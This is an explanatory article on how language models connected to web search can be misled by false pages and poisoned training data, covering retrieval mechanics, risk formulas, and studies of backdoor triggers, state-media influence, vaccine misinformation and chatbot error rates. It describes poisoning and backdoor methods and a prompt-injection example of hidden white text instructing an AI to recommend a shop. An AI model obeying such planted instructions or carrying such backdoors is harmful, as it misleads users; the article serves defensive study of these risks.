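# Language models with live search: how knowledge from training limits the effect of poisoned web pages

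## How a model and a search engine are combined, and where false content can enter

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this before release from a huge body of writing, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A model can state many facts from its weights alone, such as the capital of Peru or the boiling point of water. These facts are its trained knowledge, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge. A model's prior answer is the answer it gives to a question from trained knowledge alone.

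AI companies now also connect their models to search engines. These hybrid systems can fetch and read web pages or other documents before answering, which fixes the most obvious weakness of trained knowledge, that it goes out of date. But anyone who can publish a web page then has some chance of putting text in front of the model, and some people will use that chance to publish false content. A model that already has the right answer may ignore the false content, or it may drop that answer and repeat what it read. On some subjects the model has no answer of its own to compare with what it reads.

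### From a question to a cited answer

Google's guide to search with its Gemini models uses the sample question "Who won the euro 2024?", which is a good enough example for tracing the whole process.

The model first decides whether to search or answer directly. Google says only that the model determines whether a search can improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, gives more specific criteria. Claude searches when the question concerns recent events, current prices and scores, or details about people or companies that might have changed, and whenever the user asks it to look something up. It answers directly on topics such as established facts, mathematics and coding concepts. These criteria are not strict, since Anthropic's own sample exchange shows a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which is an established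 fact. Developers can also tell the model to search more or less readily. In some products the model always searches before it replies, as in one interface that OpenAI keeps for existing customers' software.

If the model does search, it writes a query. Google gives the example "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and a possible second query, "Spain vs England Euro 2024 final score". The second query names both finalists, which the model can only have got from its weights or from the first results. The information a model already has therefore affects which results it gets. Anthropic says simple factual questions take one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. Microsoft offers a fast mode that skips query writing and passes the user's own words straight to the search tool.

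The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. The developer can limit the list by domain, and OpenAI accepts up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains. The developer can also choose between live pages, OpenAI's default, and stored copies.

Next, text from those pages, called the retrieved text, goes into the model's context window, which holds the text available to the model as it writes. In Anthropic's basic version, every search result goes in. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a short program that removes irrelevant material. This saves money, but filtering for relevance is a poor way to catch false content, because a page that names the wrong winner of Euro 2024 is as relevant as a page that names the right one.

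Finally, the model writes that Spain beat England 2–1, with links to Al Jazeera and UEFA beside the sentences they support. OpenAI says the model often consults more pages than it cites, and it gives developers the complete list separately. A reader who opens every link can therefore still miss a page that influenced the answer.

### Trained knowledge, cutoffs and retrieval

Some of a model's trained knowledge comes from the same web that the search engine reads, but the text was collected earlier and partly cleaned. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data (text that other models wrote). It removed duplicates and filtered the data with automatic classifiers. This cleaning is imperfect, so some of what a model learns in training may be false.

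A model's knowledge from training is out of date, because the training data include nothing published after a cutoff date. Anthropic's specification sheet *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of 24 July 2026. Anthropic will not retire the model before 24 July 2027, when its knowledge will be about fourteen months behind. The older Claude Opus 4.5 has training data up to August 2025, but Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable only up to May 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for months, so the training data contain only the first thin coverage of whatever happened just before the cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may be unaware of events after the cutoff or give inaccurate information about them.

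The general method of fetching documents and having a model answer with them in view is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it under that name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One component, the retriever, turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. Another, the generator, was a language model that received the question joined to a passage and wrote the answer. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

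p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes the answer *y* given that passage. False content in a passage therefore reaches the answer only if the retriever selects the passage and the generator repeats the content. Today's assistants usually put many passages into the context window together, so the sum no longer describes them literally, but both conditions still apply.

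A model that retrieves documents can still use knowledge from its training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer. A system that only copies answers from documents would have scored zero in those cases.

For facts that change, though, the model's answers depended heavily on the documents. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them using a Wikipedia copy from each date. With the matching copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong copy, it named only 12% and 4%. The researchers switched the Wikipedia copy without retraining the model. Their generator had 400 million parameters, which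 is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how readily documents override a present-day model's prior answer. It does show that replacing the documents can change a model's answers, which makes retrieval useful for keeping facts current and is also why someone might want to tamper with it.

### The two entrances

False content can reach a hybrid system through its training data or its search results. Poisoning means deliberately placing false content where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. Pollution is a broader term for any false or low-quality content in a source, whether or not anyone meant a model to see it. Poisoning can have commercial or political motives. Marketers practise generative engine optimization (GEO), writing or planting web content so that AI assistants will cite or recommend it. Political actors may publish claims in bulk to get them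 into training data or search results, which is called LLM grooming.

False content enters slowly through training. A false page has to be online before the training cutoff, survive the filters and leave enough of a trace in the weights to affect answers, and then its author has to wait for the model's release. For Claude Opus 5, that last wait was about two months. Deleting the page after training does not correct the error, because the model no longer relies on the page itself. The error lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

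Search results have no such delay. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out that RAG systems have typically used a fixed collection of documents that few people can edit, whereas agents that research questions on the live web rely on Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries that almost anyone can add to. An edit there can reach users within hours, or as soon as the search engine picks up the new version. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that their document store was "human-writable", but on the open web that access extends to almost everyone.

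In principle, corrections take effect just as quickly, because the next search returns a clean page once the false comment is removed, but someone has to notice the comment first. Zhang and colleagues describe how Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. The source was a Reddit joke posted eleven years earlier. This was a case of pollution, since the joke's author is very unlikely to have had language models in mind.

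False content can also pass from search into training. A page that a search tool fetches today may end up in next year's training data, and there are more direct routes. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method for training an add-on memory on retrieved information, to avoid having to store and search documents. One copy of a model reads the retrieved evidence, and a second copy does not. The memory learns to shift the second copy's predictions towards those of the first. If the evidence were false, the memory would presumably learn the false content too, and retain it even after the original page was gone.

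### Grounding and hidden instructions

Companies often advertise search as a way of "grounding" a model, which usually means tying its answers to retrieved sources. Google describes a response as grounded in the search results, and Microsoft describes using top-ranked sources to ground the response. A grounded answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong. If the top result falsely states that England won Euro 2024 on penalties, an answer that repeats this and cites the page is still grounded.

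When web pages may be poisoned, the model's knowledge from training is useful as a check. A model that learned of Spain's victory in training can compare a page's account with what it learned. Whether it does so is an empirical question, but grounding in the usual sense, which means basing answers on retrieved pages, does not require it.

Knowledge from training does not protect a model against prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions aimed at the model. For instance, a line of white text on a white background might tell any AI system to recommend a certain shop. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of the page as one stream of text, and models do not reliably tell which parts they should follow. Unlike a false claim, an instruction to recommend a shop does not compete with an answer learned in training.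 Defences against injection therefore have to keep page text separate from instructions or limit what the model can do.

### A formula for the risk

For a given kind of question, the probability that a hybrid system gives a false answer is roughly

P(false answer) = (1 − s)m + s[e·a + (1 − e)r]

Here s is the chance that the system searches, and m is its error rate when it answers from trained knowledge alone. Exposure, e, is the chance that the retrieved text includes at least one page carrying the false claim. Adoption, a, is the chance that the model then repeats the claim as true. The last term, r, is the error rate when the system searches and retrieves no such page. It can be above zero because a model can misread a good page or find only an outdated one.

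Zhang and colleagues used a calculation similar to e·a in their experiments. They planted the name of a product or business and split the chance that it appeared in the finished report into the chance that the search returned the altered text and the chance that the report mentioned the name when it did. These two factors were enough because the name never appeared without exposure. Other false answers can appear without exposure, so their probability also depends on r.

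The formula is crude because it counts an answer as true whenever the model saw the false claim and did not adopt it, though the model might be wrong in some other way. It also uses a single adoption rate, although three polluted pages are presumably more convincing than one. And it should not be applied to a mixed set of questions using averages for s and m, because systems search most on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

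Three cases, with numbers invented for illustration, show how much the result can vary. In each case the system always searches (s = 1), so the result can be compared directly with m.

| Kind of question | m (no search) | e | a | r | False answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Well-covered recent event | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
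| Data void | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

For the well-known fact, searching changes almost nothing (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048), because it removes a few errors of memory and introduces about as many from polluted pages. For the recent event, it helps a great deal, because training gave the model almost no information about it and most pages are accurate. Searching doesn't help in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that unreliable ones fill the search results.

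As long as a is larger than r, searching reduces false answers only when e is below (m − r)/(a − r). For the well-known fact, that threshold is about 0.107, so a rise in exposure from 10% to 11% would make searching slightly harmful. For the data void, the threshold is 0.75, and the assumed exposure is above it. For the recent event, searching helps at any level of exposure, because even if every search returned a polluted page, the system would be wrong 50% of the time, compared with 90% without searching.

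The high m in that case assumes that the model guesses. A model that declines to answer has a low m, since "I don't know" is not a false answer. Suppose it declines nine in ten questions about recent events and guesses as badly as before on the rest. Then m drops from 0.9 to 0.09, and searching no longer reduces false answers. But without search, this cautious model is nearly useless despite its low rate of false answers, because it answers only 1% of the questions correctly. With search, it answers about 90% correctly.

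Trained knowledge enters the formula most plainly through m, but its effect on a matters more for poisoning. Cutting a by 0.1 lowers the share of false answers by 0.1 × e, which is one percentage point for the well-known fact and eight for the data void. Resistance to false pages therefore helps most on subjects where polluted pages dominate the results, and these tend to be the subjects the model learned least about in training.

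## How clean a model's training data are

A model can use its trained knowledge to catch a false claim on a web page only if its training did not teach it the same falsehood. Training data can't be assumed to be clean. Like search results, most of them come from the web, which held plenty of false and slanted writing before anyone thought of aiming it at language models.

### What a cutoff guarantees

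A page published after a model's training cutoff cannot have shaped the model's trained knowledge. Claude Opus 5, for example, has a cutoff of May 2026, so a rumour invented in July 2026 can reach it only through search. Anyone can check this by comparing the two dates, without seeing the training data, which AI companies rarely publish.

A training cutoff guarantees that a model has not learned a false claim only if the claim first appeared after the cutoff. In January 2020, during the Australian bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares the posts with the police's own update, which said that 183 people faced legal action and that police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Today's models all have cutoffs years after those posts, so any of them may have learned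 the false version. The cutoff gives no protection if a new page repeats the arson story, because the claim is older than the cutoff.

Training data from the last months before a cutoff are less trustworthy, because they can contain a rumour without the articles that later debunked it. For Claude Opus 4.5, anyone relying on the guarantee should therefore use August 2025, when its training data end, rather than the earlier date up to which its knowledge is reliable.

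### State-written news in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six studies to trace one kind of older material, news that the Chinese state writes or selects, from training data to models' answers.

The first looked for such news in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Waight and colleagues compared its Chinese part with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that human readers would generally suspect copying. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this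 compares copies found on any site with pages from Wikipedia alone. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share of matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. A model learns about Chinese politics from these documents, so the low overall average offers little reassurance to someone who asks about the subject.

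The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on the same wording. The researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A completed phrase is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failure to complete one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

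Only the third study changed a model's training and observed the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They asked each version about Chinese politics and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three sets moved answers in that direction, but scripted news moved them most. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

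This is causal evidence, but it probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. The scripted articles came last in training, and models retain late material better than early material. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese writing to offset the scripted articles.

Nobody outside the AI companies can run the same experiment on a commercial model, so the fourth study looked for indirect evidence of the effect. If state media shaped a model, its answers should favour the Chinese government more when the question is in Chinese, because state media makes up more of the Chinese training text than of the English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt. They picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, on questions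 unrelated to China. When an AI model judged the answers instead, the Chinese-prompted answer was picked between 68.8% of the time (for Claude Sonnet) and 88.2% (for Claude Opus). The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the studies with newer models on a companion website.

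The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more models' answers tended to favour its government when the prompt was in its language rather than in English.

The language tests show that changing the language changes the answers, but not that state media caused the difference. Chinese text written without state involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is. The comparison of countries is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies settles the matter alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results as a whole. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in any commercial model remains unknown.

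None of this measures falsehood, either. A scripted article can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out. Censorship adds to the problem by removing criticism from the web before a crawler can copy it, so inspecting the training data won't find it.

It is therefore more useful to call training data clean of a particular claim or campaign than to call a whole corpus clean. Training data are clean of a claim if no document in them asserts it, and clean of a campaign if they predate it. The same corpus can be clean of last week's rumour and contaminated with the bushfire story. A model trained on a contaminated corpus won't necessarily give the false answer, because that depends on what else the corpus contains.

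### The 250-document result

A widely cited estimate is that 250 false documents are enough to poison a model. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

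Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by the trigger. The model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

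Souly and colleagues implanted a reaction to a string of characters. Hardly any clean documents show what should follow that string, so the clean data did little to counteract the poisoned documents. A claim that Paris is not the capital of France would contradict an enormous number of pages that state or imply that it is. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model believe that claim.

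When the researchers implanted a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its account of the study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Triggers are a separate concern for hybrid systems, though, because a model poisoned during training could encounter one through search. Anthropic points out that someone could place the trigger on chosen websites, so that a model breaks down when it retrieves text from them. Accurate search results can't be relied on to prevent this, since a page may contain the trigger without making any false claim.

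### How repetition dilutes a false claim

A simple calculation shows why competition matters. Suppose that *t* documents in a corpus complete a certain sentence with the true answer and *f* documents complete it with a false one. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the false answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the text in the corpus as probable as possible, which for this sentence means making the following quantity as small as possible:

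−t · log(1 − q) − f · log(q)

The minimum lies at q = f/(t + f), so the model ends up giving the false answer a probability equal to its share of the documents. That probability is about 0.25% with 250 false documents and 100,000 true ones, and 83% if there are only 50 true ones. It is 100% if no document gives the true answer, however large the rest of the corpus is.

The last case resembles the trigger in the 250-document study, which explains why the amount of clean text made no difference there. For a well-known fact, a larger corpus contains more true statements, so an attacker needs more false ones to outweigh them. Rare facts lack this protection. If five web pages mention the founding date of a small company, a dozen pages with the wrong date outnumber them, and adding a trillion tokens about other subjects doesn't change that ratio.

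Real models depart from this calculation. They need some minimum exposure before they learn anything, as the failure with 100 documents suggests. They also connect related facts. Millions of pages place the French parliament and president in Paris without stating that Paris is the capital, and these pages presumably count against a false claim about the capital too. Well-connected facts would then be better protected than the formula implies.

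In two experiments that implanted false facts, a few hundred documents fell well short of producing reliable belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models further on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The models' answers typically matched the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and only 32% after 500. The small gain after 100 documents suggests that thousands might not work as they did in the first experiment, perhaps because the models and tests differ.

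Alber and colleagues published the best-known test of false claims, as opposed to triggers, in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 AI-written articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model's output contained 4.8% more harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

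An increase of 4.8% is modest, and it doesn't show that the model had lost its knowledge of what vaccines do. The unchanged scores suggest that it retained most of the true answers, but they also mean that a developer who used only standard tests would miss the damage. TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions repaired the poisoned models.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which learned from 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that a corpus 20 times as large needs 20 times as many false articles. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed did not grow with the corpus. Both can be right if false vaccine claims have to outweigh true statements, whose number grows with the corpus, while a trigger has no opposing examples to outweigh. The difference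 hardly affects an attacker's budget at that price, but it matters more for the chance of success, since 40,000 articles are harder to get past a developer's filters than 250.

### When false text comes last

Dilution weakens when a model sees the false documents late in training and close together. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight finished models further on text that included 1,000 statements naming a wrong capital for each target country, such as Berlin for France. Afterward, the models assigned a higher probability to the wrong capital than to the right one in 95.8% to 100% of cases, even though their original training data must have named the right one many times.

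However, the false training had not erased the older knowledge. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a game in which a program picks the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital 99.4% of the time when asked directly, but in the game its answers led to that card only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% after equivalent training on true statements. Across the eight models, the false training raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Total errors rose by more in most models, because a mix of true and false answers often led to a third city.

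A second experiment used the bushfire posts. One hundred misleading passages made up 1.76% of a small set of further training data, 1,760 times the share that Alber and colleagues used. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts that led to this claim did not mention arson. The model often repeated the claim without the figure of 183, so a fact-check that looks only for the wrong number would miss some of the misleading answers.

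Results from such concentrated doses are weak evidence about the effect of one false page among trillions of tokens. They are more relevant to a developer who updates an existing model with a batch of recent news, where a campaign could make up a noticeable share of the coverage of one event. Heavy poisoning might be easier to notice than light poisoning. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models trained on a small amount of false text wrote coherent justifications for the false fact when told to defend it, but with more exposure their writing became repetitive and illogical.

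### Filtering, deduplication and frozen corpora

Developers clean their data before training, and each method of cleaning works against some kinds of false content better than others.

Quality filters remove spam, broken text and machine-generated nonsense, so they might catch gibberish like that in the 250-document study. They are less likely to catch government-scripted news, because it is grammatical newspaper prose and looks like good training material. Blocking all known government and news domains would also have missed most of it, since only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from those domains. About 2.7 million matching documents would have stayed in the corpus, and the block would have removed every accurate report on the same sites.

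Alber and colleagues built a filter that instead checks the facts in a model's medical output against a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

That is good performance on a model's answers, but training data are harder to filter because falsehoods are much rarer in them. If a filter with the same catch rate ran over the 100 billion tokens in the vaccine experiment and wrongly flagged 1% of the good text (an invented figure), it would remove 919,000 false tokens and about a billion good ones. That loss could do more harm than its size suggests, because the mistakes would probably fall on genuine medical writing about the same subjects, which dilutes the false claims.

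Deduplication deletes repeated copies of a text. It is very effective against a campaign that posts one article on a thousand websites, ideally reducing *f* from 1,000 to 1. It also removes copies of true reports, such as a news agency story that hundreds of papers carried, so a fact can lose some of the repetition that protected it. Paraphrases usually survive deduplication. The 3.1 million matches were still in CulturaX after it was deduplicated, presumably because each page worded the script, or the text around it, a little differently.

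Paraphrases are also quick to produce now. Futurism reports that Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. Variety matters most for implausible claims. In *Believe It or Not*, belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the total amount of training held constant. For plausible claims, a small set of documents seen many times worked about as well as a large one. Deduplication would stop an attack that repeats a small set of documents, but not one that uses thousands of differently worded articles.

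A developer can also freeze the corpus, using only text collected before AI-written pages became common. CulturaX comes close, since its newest listed component dates from January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Freezing keeps out later AI-written text and campaigns, and it gives defenders years to inspect a dataset that attackers can no longer add to. But CulturaX already contained the scripted articles when it was assembled, and a frozen corpus keeps old falsehoods without the later corrections.

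The bigger drawback of freezing the training data is that the model lacks newer information. A model trained only on text from before 2023 has to search for anything about later events. This avoids a small risk of contamination in training but adds a larger one in search, which is a poor tradeoff for news and possibly a good one for chemistry or medieval history.

### From today's web into the next model

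Few developers would accept that tradeoff for a general assistant, so they collect new text for each new model. This text includes pages that today's models can access only through search. Anthropic says that models learn from public text such as personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that might end up in training data.

An attacker is far from certain to get any one page into the training data. Anthropic argues that this is harder for attackers than producing enough pages, since someone who could guarantee a place for one page could simply make it longer. Wikipedia offers one of the better chances. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training dataset. The 0.27% figure is an upper limit, not a measure of what anyone has done,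 but it is 270 times the share of false text in the vaccine experiment. If a volunteer reverts a false edit after an hour, later readers won't see it, but a copy that a crawler made for a dataset within that hour still contains it.

Poisoned models are difficult to repair. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models further on the true capitals, the models named the right cities again, but their decisions in the card game did not recover. Training a new model from scratch on better data would avoid this problem but cost far more.

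Retraining can also make a model's prior answer less useful as a check. Suppose a false claim first appears online in October 2026. A model with an earlier cutoff was not trained on the claim and can, in principle, detect that it conflicts with what the model learned. The training data of a 2027 model may include the original page and hundreds of articles that repeat it. If that model then finds the claim in a search, its trained knowledge and the retrieved text agree, but both come from the same source. Their agreement therefore does not confirm the claim, and the older model would be better for checking it. Bulk publishers such as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, could benefit from the same pages twice, first in search results and then in training.

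## When the system searches, and what it loses by answering from training alone

Switching search off would keep out every false page published after a model's training cutoff, but also all the accurate news since then, so most assistants search for some questions and answer the rest from training. How they choose determines which questions a polluted page can affect.

### How a system decides

The simplest method is to search on every query. A fixed rule, such as searching whenever the question contains a year or a word like "latest", is almost as simple. A developer can also use a classifier, a small separate model that predicts from the question whether searching would help. Or the language model itself can decide whether to search, as Google's and Anthropic's models do.

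All the selective methods make mistakes. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" contains no word that suggests recent news, so a simple rule could miss that the answer changes. A model that decides for itself when to search has a harder problem, because nothing in its weights indicates whether a fact has changed since the cutoff.

### Searching only for obscure subjects

Mallen and colleagues tested an early rule of this kind, called adaptive retrieval, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). The system answers from trained knowledge if the subject is popular and fetches a document if the subject is obscure. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and set the threshold separately for each type of question, such as who directed a film.

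One study tested models on 14,000 questions written from a public database of facts. A version of GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly, compared with about 35% of the whole set. Size made little difference on the obscure questions, since a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and one with 20 billion got 16%. These models are very old now, but the pattern is what we would expect if models learn facts through repetition.

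Next, they gave GPT-3 the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph for every question and compared its answers with and without it.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from training alone | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from training alone | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong that had been right. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it hurt. Nobody had planted anything in these paragraphs. Text that didn't answer the question was often enough to make the model drop a correct answer. The best version of adaptive retrieval reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

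Mallen and colleagues did not study attacks, but their rule has a drawback for security because the system searches most on the subjects where the model has the least knowledge to judge a page by.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all questions are about popular subjects and half are about obscure ones. One search in ten returns a false claim, which the model adopts 20% of the time on popular subjects and 80% of the time on obscure ones. If the system always searches, 5% of its answers repeat a false claim. If it searches only for obscure subjects, that share drops to 4%, but the share of searches that end in a false answer rises from 5% to 8%.

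Selective searching is therefore safer overall in this example, even though each search is riskier. In practice the risk per search is probably even higher, because obscure subjects have fewer accurate pages to compete with a false one. Tests that plant false claims about famous facts would miss most of this risk, since a selective system would rarely search for those facts.

### How often current assistants search

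Current assistants differ widely in how readily they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, given the same 1,000 user prompts, GPT searched for 140 and Claude for 825. Even if both resisted false pages equally well, Claude would have had almost six times as many chances to read one. In real conversations, the share of prompts that lead to a search has risen steadily, and it is higher for travel than for health.

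Google's AI Overviews appear to use fewer web pages for settled facts than for other questions. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that they linked to a median of nine pages per query, compared with zero for a GPT model with an optional search tool. But the Overviews used two pages or fewer for 15% of queries, which tended to be short factual questions such as the capital of South Korea. This resembles adaptive retrieval, though the mechanism may be different.

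OpenAI's newer models also take less of each answer from training. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) describes a test in which seven releases answered the same 90 questions from prospective buyers, with search optional. GPT-4.1 took about half of its answer from training, and later models took far less. Buyers ask about prices and features, which change often, so the shift may be smaller on other subjects.

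Trained knowledge can still influence what a system searches for. According to *What Drives AI Citations* (2026), ChatGPT adds a brand the user did not mention to 28% of its search queries, compared with 5% for Gemini. Some of those names come from a first round of results, and others presumably from training.

### What a model misses without search

A model without search gives wrong answers or none to almost all questions about facts newer than its training cutoff. *Look It Up* (2025) reports zero accuracy without retrieval for every model on its "dynamic" questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 difficult questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before the test was built. All 11 models tested scored below 2% without search and between 28% and 43.2% with it.

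Search also helps with questions that models can partly answer from memory. In *Look It Up*, it raised accuracy by 62% for GPT-5-mini and about 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, relative to their scores without search. Larger models gained less. On the dynamic questions, a much simpler system beat the models' built-in search by a wide margin. It ran one Google search per question and gave the model a summary of the top two titles and snippets. One possible reason is that the simpler system searched every time, whereas a model with a search tool can choose not to use it.

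A model without search may deny that a real event happened, which is worse than declining to answer. For example, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026 and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A model with a May 2026 cutoff and no search has no record of any attack. It might correctly reject the claim that Ukraine bombed the monastery, but only because it has no such record, and reject the true report that Russia did for the same reason.

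### NewsGuard's before-and-after comparison

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard used ten claims, each in three versions: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The 2024 figures come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). The 2025 figures come from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), except the last, which is the remainder.

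| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard describes a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots stopped declining questions about the news as they gained live search, but began to pick up falsehoods from unreliable sites.

The rise in repeated false claims from 18% to 35% makes the change look worse than it was, because the chatbots also debunked false claims more often. If they had answered every question in 2024, with the same error rate as on those they did answer, they would have repeated false claims 26% of the time. On that assumption, about half of the increase came from answering more questions and the rest from a higher error rate. The questions they declined in 2024 may well have been harder than average, in which case answering more questions explains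 more of the increase.

Search may have contributed to both changes, but the comparison can't establish that because companies also replaced their models during the year and changed how cautious the models were. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that in 2024 companies trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. Relaxing that policy would have reduced refusals even without search.

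The results for individual chatbots don't fully fit the explanation either. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch, yet its rate of false claims rose from zero in 2024 to 46% in August 2025, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). Claude gained web search in March 2025, but its rate stayed the same. With only 30 prompts per chatbot, some of these differences could be chance.

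The claims changed as well, since NewsGuard tests whatever falsehoods are spreading that month. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 shows a decrease instead, with the rate of false claims falling from 30% in NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* for 2024 to 20% in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Using August 2024 as the starting month favored finding an increase.

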